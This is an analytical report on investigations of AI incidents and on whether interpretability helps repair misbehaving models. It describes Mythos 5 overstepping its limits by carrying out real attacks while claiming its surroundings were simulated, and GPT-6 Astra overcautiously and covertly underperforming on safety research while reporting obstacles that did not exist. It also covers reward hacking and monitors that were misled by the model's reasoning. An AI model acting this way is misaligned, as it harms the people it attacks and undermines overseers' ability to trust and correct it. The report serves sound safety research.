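Anthropic says the white-box results on Mythos 5 are inconclusive on their own but weakly suggest that the model's statements didn't fully reflect its internal state. It trusts the chain of thought and the answers to follow-up questions most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. It is less sure about the replays and the interpretability tools.

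In July, the company mistakenly believed what Mythos 5 said about its surroundings in its chain of thought. The September assessment also used the chain of thought, but it compared the model's statements with each other, with those of fresh copies and with its actions, and treated the contradictions as evidence.

Both main diagnoses hold without the NLA and template-lens results. The diagnosis of biased reasoning is based on the fresh copies and the repeated questions, and that of recklessness mostly on the transcripts and the edited replays. The white-box tools added a hint that Mythos 5 had unspoken doubts. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so the most serious question, whether it did so knowingly, remains open.

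The white-box work also only read activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already shown that researchers can edit an NLA's description and use the result to steer the model. Anthropic could have changed "real" to "simulated" in the 44 suspicious cases, or the reverse elsewhere, and counted how often the model still went ahead. It reports no such experiment, so even a true "this is real" signal may not have influenced what the model did.

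The case for internal evidence is stronger in monitoring. One of Anthropic's monitors reads transcripts after the fact and looks for sabotage and extreme recklessness. It flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could see the model's reasoning, which led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. It flagged about 50% when the reasoning was removed. A monitor that used activations wouldn't have to rely on the model's reasoning, though these results give little reason to think that current NLAs are reliable enough for the job. Hiding the reasoning from the monitor is simpler and worked fairly well.

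### The search for a training cause

Anthropic next looked for the source of the biased reasoning. It wrote 12 scenarios that tended to elicit it, ran each five times per model, and had another model score the reasoning from 1 to 10, where 1 is best. Mythos 5 averaged about 4. Most older models scored somewhat worse, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 averaged about 1.7 and 1.6. The flaw was therefore not new in Mythos 5, but Mythos 5 acted on it unusually often. In a simulated version of the exercises, it took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, compared with 21–39% for most of the other models.

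The company then looked for the habit in the training data. Language-model classifiers flagged mild forms of it in 2–3% of Mythos 5's reinforcement-learning episodes. Typically, the model identified the rule it was breaking and reasoned that the tests wouldn't check for the violation. The rate fell from 3.4% early in training to 2.0% late, whereas it should have risen if training had been rewarding the habit.

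Behavior closer to the incident was rarer. In about 0.025% of episodes, Mythos 5 justified reckless or dishonest acts by saying that its surroundings were simulated. These cases clustered in tasks where the model operated a mock website or computer and a flaw blocked the intended solution. In one case, it used a colleague's credit card, reasoning that it was in a sandbox anyway. The model was in fact in a sandbox during training, which may have taught it to assume a simulation whenever it was unsure.

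This is a plausible origin, but the numbers don't fully match it. During training, the rate for Mythos 5 fell from 0.65% to 0.14% of episodes from the affected kinds of task. Opus 5 ended slightly higher, at 0.21%, but showed much less biased reasoning in the 12 scenarios. Anthropic concluded it couldn't identify a single root cause.

Anthropic found training tasks that reduce the behaviour. These tasks can't be completed legitimately, and they reward the model only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with early forms of the tasks and one without. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but staff found it more usable, and the company released it. Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake.

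To measure the effect of a wider range of alignment tasks, researchers took a checkpoint from midway through training and trained it further with those tasks. Its mean biased-reasoning score fell from 5.2 to 2.8. The released model, which came from the same checkpoint, scored 4.1. Ordinary training therefore accounts for about 1.1 points of the drop, and the extra tasks for perhaps another 1.3.

That is decent evidence for the remedy but much weaker evidence about the cause, because extra training in accepting failure could reduce the habit wherever it came from. The comparison also uses only one checkpoint from each branch, and Anthropic mentions elsewhere that alignment scores vary between runs. The 12 scenarios were also simulations, so model outputs claiming that nothing was real were correct.

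Interpretability doesn't seem to have guided this remedy. Anthropic searched for a cause using behavioural tests and transcript classifiers, and it mentions no use of NLAs, features or probes in that search. The timing also suggests this, because Anthropic had the first alignment tasks ready when it trained Mythos 5, before anyone knew about the break-in. By the end of August, it had already reported that such tasks could reduce reward hacking, which means earning rewards by tricking the training process instead of doing the work.

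The August work also tested another possible cause, learning to cheat during training. Researchers trained a Claude model on 80 real training environments that models could cheat in, and the resulting model was willing to take long sequences of harmful actions to complete a task. In a simplified simulation of the attack on Hugging Face, it attacked the company in 38% of runs, while no production model did so. This shows that learning to cheat can lead to serious misbehaviour. It doesn't show that cheating explains Mythos 5's behaviour, because Mythos 5 was one of the production models that never attacked in the simulation.

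Anthropic now has an unusually clean pair of models for diffing. The released Mythos 5 and the version with extra alignment tasks share most of their training history but differ in how readily they rationalise. Comparing their activations on the incident transcript might show what the extra tasks changed and whether that change is connected to the "this is real" signals. Anthropic hasn't reported such a comparison.

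### Investigations by outsiders

Mythos 5 also caused a separate incident in July, during a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). This time the testers had deliberately given it internet access. It submitted malicious code to a real software project and invented people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, but the attempt failed. AISI (2026) published an investigation in October, and Anthropic released its own analysis the same day.

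*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) relies on simulated replications, the model's reasoning and direct questions. Mythos 5 again argued, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, if asked, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The report recommends that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment even if the model says it is in a simulation.

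Anthropic's October results repeat the momentum effect in a stronger form. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (2026), Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, but in only 13% when researchers first edited the model's own notes to warn that real people could be harmed. Once the attack was under way, the model stopped on its own in 2% of replays, and in 5% with explicit evidence that the developers were real. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that three other models began the attack in 0–13% of replays from the same kind of starting point.

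The warning in the notes worked much better than the certificate details had in the earlier incident. This may be because the model gives more weight to conclusions in its own notes than to evidence it has to interpret. The internal research model's behavior was consistent with this when researchers wrote the conclusion into its reasoning. But the October warning also mentioned harm to people, which the certificates didn't, so the location of the text wasn't the only difference between the two experiments.

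METR agreed to investigate all four of the September incidents independently. The agreement gives it access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees who may share confidential information. The agreement ran for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. METR doesn't appear to have published its findings as of early December 2026, so nobody outside Anthropic has publicly checked the white-box results. Anthropic released the Mythos 5 transcript, so others can repeat the reading and some of the tests on outputs, but they can't repeat the NLA analysis without the model's activations.

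### Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier model, is a useful comparison because researchers intervened on its activations. The white-box findings in its system card, which Anthropic published in April 2026, include the steering results that Peiris cites. Steering the model toward positive emotions made destructive actions more common.

Those steering results are stronger evidence than any white-box result in the September assessment, because they show that changing an internal state changes the behaviour. They also show that making the model feel better about its work, which someone might try as a fix after seeing desperation rise before cheating, could have made it more destructive. However, they don't show what caused any particular destructive action.

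For another problem with the same model, Anthropic found a likely cause and a remedy by reading text. In February, staff noticed during training that the model was writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had apparently generalised from training environments where the prompt did mention one. It was also adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic says it went back to a checkpoint from three days earlier, before the model had learned these habits, and changed the environments so that the model wouldn't learn them again.

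Mythos Preview also searched for user credentials through low-level access to running programs, which Anthropic now cites as a milder instance of the recklessness in the later break-ins. The company had therefore recognised the tendency and examined Mythos Preview's internals months before Mythos 5 entered real systems. But the pre-release tests of Mythos 5 did not reveal that the problem had become this severe, because none of them combined an unsolvable exercise with mixed signs about whether the setting was simulated or real.

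### GPT-6 Astra and safety research

OpenAI's November 2026 report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, describes a behaviour that is harder to detect than a break-in. In August, staff using GPT-6 Astra, the company's flagship model at the time, for safety research noticed that it was dropping working solutions and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. The Chinese technology news site IT之家 reports in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* that one researcher made no progress for days on a project about sabotage by models, then advanced quickly after switching to a different model.

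OpenAI confirmed the behaviour with matched pairs of coding tasks. The two versions in each pair had the same underlying code and differed only in their names, comments and documentation, which made one look like safety research and the other like capabilities work. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden grading items in the safety version and 16% in the capabilities version. The older GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no difference. The pairs are good controls, and they gave OpenAI a measured effect to explain rather than just complaints.

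The chain of thought explained part of it. thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, quotes OpenAI's statement that most of the suspicious sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and that the company's monitors didn't flag them as misalignment. OpenAI then removed groups of runs to see what happened to the six-point gap:

| Runs removed | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
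|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also runs that state an intention to withhold help secretly | 4.7 |
| Also runs with any ethical doubt, however brief | 0.75 |

The last step removes nearly all of the gap, so ethical doubt is closely associated with the poor work. It may not be the cause, because the tasks that raise doubts might differ in other ways from those that don't. However, in an experiment, telling Astra to be careful made the gap 50% larger, which also suggests a link. OpenAI's simplest hypothesis is that Astra is overcautious about safety research. OpenAI found no sign in Astra's reasoning of a strategy to obstruct that research or hide its abilities, but it can't exclude motives that Astra never wrote down.

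OpenAI also traced the behaviour through training. The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. In some tests, one of the graders used in that training gave higher scores to quietly reduced help than to refusing or finishing the job. IT之家 reports that the company couldn't establish whether this grader was responsible. One fine-tuning data set made the model more likely to invent restrictions and to stop work on safety grounds, but further experiments didn't show that it alone could explain the behaviour.

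In the most interesting test, OpenAI subtracted the weight changes produced by training on that data set from the finished model. Astra then completed more of the safety tasks, and the gap disappeared. OpenAI didn't treat this result as locating the cause. Subtracting weight changes isn't part of normal training, and it may remove caution in general, including caution Astra had learned elsewhere. Like steering, it can suppress a behaviour without revealing its cause.

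OpenAI used matched tasks, searched reasoning logs, changed instructions, compared training stages, examined a grader and subtracted weights. The detailed account in IT之家 mentions no SAE, probe, activation oracle or other tool that reads activations. OpenAI had shown interest in such tools, writing in its system card for Astra that auditing techniques beyond the chain of thought were more important because the model could evade chain-of-thought monitors when testers instructed it to.

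Astra would be a good target for interpretability auditing. OpenAI has a confirmed behaviour, an early reinforcement learning snapshot with almost no gap, and the finished model with a gap of six points. It could look for features that become more active on safety tasks between the snapshot and the finished model, then test whether suppressing them restores the missing work. It could also compare good and poor attempts at the same safety task, especially attempts whose reasoning shows no ethical doubt. This would be more useful than comparing the safety and capabilities versions of a task, because the activations would differ wherever the wording does.

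OpenAI has so far confirmed the behaviour, identified several partial causes and found one intervention that removes the performance gap but doesn't explain it. It is developing new tests and monitors for this kind of underperformance and plans to adjust how it trains later models.

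## Whether locating a cause has led to a repair

A lab that thinks it knows why its agent plants bugs can alter the finished model or train a new version differently. It should compare the result of either approach with a repair that needs no knowledge of the cause, such as further training on good examples. If the simpler repair works as well, finding the cause didn't help fix the behavior, though it may have explained it.

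Most of the evidence comes from experiments on emergent misalignment, which researchers can easily create. Their goal differs slightly from the lab's. They usually want a model that a customer fine-tunes on a narrow task to learn that task without becoming malicious elsewhere. The lab wants to remove the narrow behaviour itself while keeping the agent's coding ability.

### Changing the finished model

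The quickest repair is to steer the model away from a direction $d$ whenever it runs. The weights stay the same, so the lab has to keep applying the correction, and anyone who obtains the weights can leave it out.

Chen and colleagues (2025) introduced persona vectors, which are directions for character traits. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, describe how to build an "evil" vector. Researchers tell a model to be evil in one system prompt and helpful in another, and ask it the same questions under both. Another model grades the answers, and the researchers keep only the questions on which both prompts had the intended effect. They then subtract the average activation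 for the helpful answers from the average for the evil ones.

This recipe doesn't use the incident. The lab itself has to choose the trait, and choosing "evil", "careless" or "hostile to oversight" would produce different vectors for the same planted bug.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a version of Llama-3.3-70B that, after training on risky financial advice, gave misaligned answers 40.7% of the time. Steering this version towards honesty with a vector from the original model made misaligned answers rarer and partly restored its alignment score.

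The side effects can be severe, though. In *Follow-up experiments on preventative steering* (2025), Chen and Arditi taught a small Qwen model 1,000 facts about recent events, which also made it more likely to make things up. It answered 93% of questions about the new facts correctly. Steering it away from hallucination returned its hallucinations to their original level, but accuracy on the new facts fell to 37%. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, also dropped substantially.

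The lab can also ablate the direction, or whole parts of the model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) examines three misaligned models with the same base model. For each one, the researchers ranked the attention heads, which move information between tokens, and replaced the output of the top five with the base model's output. This reduced misaligned answers much more than replacing random heads from the same layers did, and the answers stayed coherent. The comparison with random heads is important because damaging any part of a model might make it misbehave less. The researchers checked other abilities only with 30 maths questions.

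The lab can make an ablation permanent by editing the weights. Replacing a matrix $W$ that writes into the activations with $(I - dd^\top)W$ prevents it from writing anything along $d$. Results for misalignment have been discouraging so far. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) tried three kinds of weight edit on a misaligned 14-billion-parameter model, and all of them left the tendency in place.

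### Changing the training

If the lab can retrain the model, the most direct repair is to remove the training examples that taught it the trait. The trait's direction in the model's activations can help the lab find them. The lab measures how far each training answer lies along that direction and compares this with the model's own answer to the same question. The examples with the largest excess would pull the model furthest towards the trait. Some of these may be harmless, such as a lesson on how to recognise sabotage, so someone should read them before the lab removes any.

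This kind of repair has worked outside misalignment research. Orgad and colleagues cite a robotics project that used influence functions, which estimate how each training example affects a model's behaviour. The project removed harmful demonstrations and achieved state-of-the-art results with 33% of the original data. The faulty data behind the Russian replies to English prompts would have been a good candidate for the same method.

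In preventive steering, the lab keeps the bad examples in the training data but adds the unwanted direction to the model's activations during training, then stops adding it afterward. A simplified example shows why this can work. Suppose the model starts at 0 along the "evil" direction, and the bad examples are easiest to predict at 5. Ordinary training will change the weights until they produce 5. If the lab adds 5 during training, the model is already at 5, so training doesn't push the weights toward the trait. When the lab stops adding the 5, the model returns to 0. If the lab had added 8, training would have pushed the weights to −3 to bring the total to 5, and the finished model would show less of the trait than it did originally.

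In Chen and Arditi's experiment, preventive steering brought hallucination down to its original level while accuracy on the new facts stayed at 79%, compared with 37% for steering at run time. MMLU scores didn't fall. The method also did no measurable harm when they used it on medical data that didn't teach any bad trait.

But MMLU can miss important side effects. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on data that encouraged hallucination and added the hallucination vector at various strengths. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest steering cut the success rate of harmful requests from 72.3% to 4.4%, while the hallucination score stayed at 77.3%. So the vector affected refusals much more than hallucination, the trait it was meant to control. The change in refusals was mostly an improvement, because the hallucination data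 had weakened them.

With sycophancy data, the side effects were smaller and less consistent. Qwen2.5-14B's compliance with unsafe prompts rose from 42% to 59% on one benchmark and fell from 67% to 61% on another. These are single runs, so some of the changes may be noise. Hallucination fell much less in Tang and colleagues' work than in Chen and Arditi's, possibly because Tang and colleagues steered at only one layer while Chen and Arditi steered at all of them. Still, a lab that checked only general knowledge and the target trait would have missed these side effects.

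Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, removes unwanted directions during training. The researchers first collect directions that are active on the fine-tuning data, for example from an SAE. They read the text on which each direction is most active and pick out the ones that represent something the model shouldn't learn. Then they fine-tune the model with those directions removed from its activations:

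$$a' = a - UU^\top a$$

The columns of $U$ are the unwanted directions, at right angles to each other and of length one. The model can't use these directions, so during training it has to learn another way to predict the examples.

Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) report in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that this method reduced emergent misalignment about tenfold in the two models Casademunt and colleagues tested (24 and 32 billion parameters). They also note that the method needs an SAE for each model and a person to interpret the features. Unlike a persona vector, the directions come from the training data that caused the problem, so this method is a better example of a repair that depends on finding a cause.

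Nadaf got a larger effect with a similar method. He found the directions by having the unmodified model read identical answers after two prompts, one describing the speaker as reckless and the other describing the same speaker as cautious. Because the answers were identical, the difference in activations reflected how the speaker had been described. Removing these directions throughout training on bad data cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while removing the same number of random directions changed nothing. Adding the directions to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, so they are both necessary for the behaviour and able to produce it.

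The repair also kept the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data. That would make the repair useless to a customer with a legitimate task. The lab with the planted bug might welcome this effect, provided the agent could still learn to write good code, but Nadaf's result doesn't show whether it could.

### Repairs that need no cause

Wang and colleagues took the version of GPT-4o that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it further on secure code. After about 120 examples, its misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from one ambiguous answer. Training on correct health advice instead, for the same number of steps, reduced the score to 0.5%, even though the advice was unrelated to code.

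The repair was incomplete after 180 steps, when some bad behaviours still hadn't returned to their original levels on a wider set of tests. The model trained on health advice was also more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Unrelated good data may therefore mainly stop the bad behaviour from spreading, without removing the original habit. A lab repairing a planted bug should therefore train on sound edits to monitoring code, and not just on good behaviour in general.

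A later study, *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026), casts some doubt on how easy this kind of repair is. The researchers alternated between bad and good financial advice when training Qwen2.5-14B. At first, 40 good examples seemed enough to realign the model, and a second round of bad advice didn't misalign it again. They then noticed that the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When they matched the lengths, the rapid realignment largely disappeared, and a realigned model could become misaligned again. The original result on GPT-4o may not have this problem, but anyone who uses benign data as a baseline should check for it.

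Stopping the training earlier can also work. Schreiber and Goldstein trained 12 open models on insecure code and found seven runs that became misaligned. In five of those runs, they could stop training before the misalignment appeared and keep at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. But the task was writing insecure code, and early stopping preserved that behavior while preventing only the broader misalignment, so it would be a poor repair for a planted bug.

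The most useful direct comparison is by Kaczér and colleagues. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four sets of bad data, on insecure code and on legal, medical and security advice, and tried several defences during training. The table gives the average percentages across the four:

| Defence during training | Broadly misaligned answers | Incoherent answers | Narrow bad behaviour learned |
|---|---|---|---|
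| None | 18.8 | 18.1 | 35.7 |
| Preventive steering with an "evil" vector | 0.8 | 4.1 | 22.8 |
| 5% benign data, selected | 1.0 | 13.4 | 36.3 |
| 5% benign data, random | 2.2 | 18.5 | 35.5 |
| Penalty for drifting from the original model | 1.6 | 1.3 | 19.2 |
| System prompt telling the model to be evil | 11.5 | 14.0 | 34.6 |

Preventive steering and selected benign data reduced broad misalignment about equally well, and the small difference between them means little with one run per data set. Steering gave more coherent answers. It also made the model learn less of the narrow bad behaviour. Kaczér and colleagues count this as a drawback because they want customers to be able to train on unusual tasks, but the lab would count it as a benefit. Penalising drift from the original model had the same benefit without requiring a located direction, although it stopped the model from learning an artificial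 algebra task that redefined the usual operators.

Steering did much worse in reinforcement learning. Without a defence, training on maths problems raised a smaller Qwen model's accuracy from 66% to 91%. With the "evil" vector added, accuracy stayed at 66% at low strength and fell to 38% at high strength. Mixing in benign data did no harm. Steering may do worse here because the model learns from its own attempts in reinforcement learning, and the vector distorts them. This is a serious limitation for real incidents such as GPT-6 Astra's poor work on safety research, which grew during reinforcement learning.

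The selected benign data is interesting for another reason. To choose it, Kaczér and colleagues scored each candidate example by how much worse misaligned models were at predicting its answer than the aligned model:

$$s = \frac{\bar L_{\text{misaligned}} - L_{\text{aligned}}}{L_{\text{aligned}} + \varepsilon}$$

Here $L$ is the loss on the answer, averaged over its tokens, and $\varepsilon$ is a small constant. For the misaligned models, $L$ is also averaged over several models. They kept the highest-scoring examples and dropped the refusals, which had made the model's answers less coherent. None of the misaligned models had trained on the data set under test. So a known misbehaving model can help with a repair even if nobody looks inside it. The lab could use its own agent the same way, to find the good examples it predicts worst.

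In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) compared two ways to repair a model after it had become misaligned. They trained Gemma3-4B, a model that handles images and text, on racially stereotyped answers about photographs of faces, and it became misaligned on unrelated questions too. Further training on benign examples reduced the misalignment more than steering did, but neither eliminated it.

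Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that concept ablation fine-tuning offers a better trade-off between alignment and task performance than their own early stopping. This is the best evidence here for a repair based on located concepts, but it isn't a direct comparison because they didn't run the method on their own models.

### Where a fact is stored and where to edit it

Some years earlier, researchers who edit facts in language models faced the question of whether location matters. The natural way to make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris is to find where the model stores "Seattle" and change the weights there.

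A method called causal tracing was supposed to find the place. Researchers add noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", so that it no longer predicts "Seattle". They then copy the original activation $v$ back in at one token and a few neighbouring layers, and measure how much of the prediction returns:

$$\text{tracing effect} = p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise}, v) - p(\text{Seattle} \mid \text{noise})$$

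A large effect suggests that those layers hold the fact.

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether edits work best where the tracing effect is largest. They edited 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, each at several layers. At layer 6, where researchers usually made such edits, success was slightly less likely when the tracing effect was larger, with a correlation of −0.13. At most other layers the correlation was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

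This may be partly because facts are easy to overwrite. The edits had average success scores above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so an edit at one layer can evidently override a fact stored elsewhere. Hase and colleagues also tried four other kinds of edit, including one designed to resemble causal tracing as closely as possible. Tracing helped predict that edit's success, but always choosing an early or middle layer still worked better.

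The tracing results can also be unstable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) gives an example in which causal tracing pointed to layers 12, 16 and 20 for three wordings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

Later work suggests that location does matter if the goal is to remove a fact and not just change the model's answer. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) edited facts stored in three open models about which sport various athletes play. Earlier research had found that such models first look up the sport, adding it to their representation of the athlete, and later extract it to form the answer. Causal tracing tends to pick out the parts that do the extraction, whereas Guo, Syed and colleagues trained only the layers that do the lookup.

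The researchers tested the edited models with multiple-choice questions about the athletes, a format they hadn't used in the editing. Only the lookup edits carried over to a meaningful extent. They also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and asked about the other half. Models edited using causal tracing recovered as much as 63% of the supposedly forgotten facts, compared with about 20% for models with lookup edits. But when the researchers edited every athlete in a sport at once, most choices of location worked about equally well.

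In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained models on the personal details of invented people while allowing those details to change only certain weights, so they knew in advance where the information was stored. They then used three existing methods to erase the details of some of these people, and scored how closely the weights each method changed matched the correct ones. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best of the three scored 0.515, but it still suppressed the details almost as well as a method that was given the correct weights.

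The difference appeared after further training on other people's details. Models edited with the method that used the known location leaked the fewest erased email addresses. For numbers such as those on driver's licences, the best existing method prevented leaks just as well. Boglioni and colleagues warn that ordinary models may not store information so compactly. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (2026) similarly reports that erasing knowledge does less damage in models that keep different kinds of knowledge more separate.

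A repair can last longer if it is made at the true location of the cause, but current methods often fail to find that location. This evidence concerns facts that a model has learned. The habit of planting bugs may instead depend on many parts of the model that also do useful work, which would make a precise edit harder.

### Telling a removed cause from a suppressed symptom

A repaired agent that plants no bugs on the original transcript may have stopped planting them everywhere, or only in that situation. To find out which, the lab should test it in other situations. If the lab trained the repair on monitoring code in Python, it should try other languages, other safeguards such as access controls, and prompts meant to bring the behavior back.

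Schreiber and Goldstein's early-stopped models show why a repair should be tested with adversarial prompts. DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B both looked aligned on the ordinary test. Under adversarial prompts, DeepSeek still behaved about as well as a version trained on secure code, but Qwen behaved like the fully misaligned version. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a similar problem with inoculation prompting, in which researchers tell the model to misbehave during training so that it links the behaviour to the instruction. This reduced misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to 3%, but targeted prompts could restore much of it.

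Another test is to retrain the repaired agent on a few examples of the bad behaviour and see how quickly the habit returns. Any model can learn to plant bugs, so the lab needs a comparison model that never had the habit. Suppose the comparison model needs 500 examples before it plants bugs in a tenth of new tasks. If the repaired agent needs only 50, much of the original cause probably remains. If it needs about 500, the repair may have removed the cause. After Nadaf's most precise weight edit, misalignment came back as readily as in an unedited model. About 97% of the structure that carried it had re-formed inside the space the edit had cleared, although a measurement right after the edit would have shown that space to be empty.

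The lab should also test related behaviours, good and bad. An agent that no longer plants bugs might still switch off logging, or might refuse to work on monitoring code at all. An agent that refused would score perfectly on a count of planted bugs. Tang and colleagues needed three safety benchmarks to see what the sycophancy vector had done, because in every model at least two of the scores moved in opposite directions.

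The lab shouldn't rely on the same detector to guide the repair and to confirm that it worked, because training a model against a detector can teach the model to evade it.

### The debate over surgical fixes

In 2026, researchers disagreed about how close interpretability is to producing precise repairs. Orgad and colleagues argue for pursuing them because retraining a flawed model is expensive and can introduce new problems, whereas a developer who knew which components were responsible could fix only those. They hope this will eventually allow quick fixes when new failures appear after release, but concede it is "not yet fully practical". They also cite AxBench, a benchmark on which prompting and fine-tuning often controlled models better than interpretability methods did.

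*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu et al., 2026) explains why such repairs often fail. Changing a feature usually affects other behaviours too. The same change can work on one input and fail on a similar one. And several features may all seem to control a behaviour, with no principled way to choose the real cause. The persona features have this last problem, since ten of them strongly controlled malice in GPT-4o. The paper also mentions a refusal feature that researchers had found in chat conversations but that failed to carry over to ordinary web text.

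In one reported success, doctors corrected the medical concepts that a model had inferred from knee X-rays, and its diagnoses improved. In another, researchers improved a model's performance on some coding tasks by steering it with features for regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. Both cases had a narrow target and a clear measure of success. The X-ray model also had an unusual advantage because its designers had built it to reason through concepts that doctors could read and change.

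The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Isabelle Lee and Fazl Barez co-wrote both papers, and both papers argue that interpretability should make claims that experiments can test. They disagree mainly over how much current methods can do. On misalignment, the experiments support a fairly modest answer. Intervening on located directions can prevent or suppress bad behaviour in small and medium-sized models, sometimes very effectively, but it hasn't clearly worked better than training on well-chosen data.

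In the 2025 and 2026 incidents described earlier, no developer reported fixing a released model by changing a feature or direction it had located. Developers went back to earlier versions or changed the training instead. They may have made repairs that they haven't published, but the public evidence for targeted fixes still comes from laboratory experiments.

A developer who has confirmed a misbehaviour could properly test whether locating its cause helps repair it by starting several copies of the model from the same point and giving each repair the same amount of compute. One copy would get a repair aimed at the located cause, one would get the same intervention on random directions, and one would train on benign examples matched in length to the bad ones. The developer would then compare how often each copy misbehaves in new situations, how quickly it relearns the behaviour, and how well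 it still does its ordinary work. If the located repair didn't beat the random one, knowing the location would not have helped. If it beat the random repair but not the benign examples, the developer would have found a way to change the behaviour but would have no practical reason to use it.
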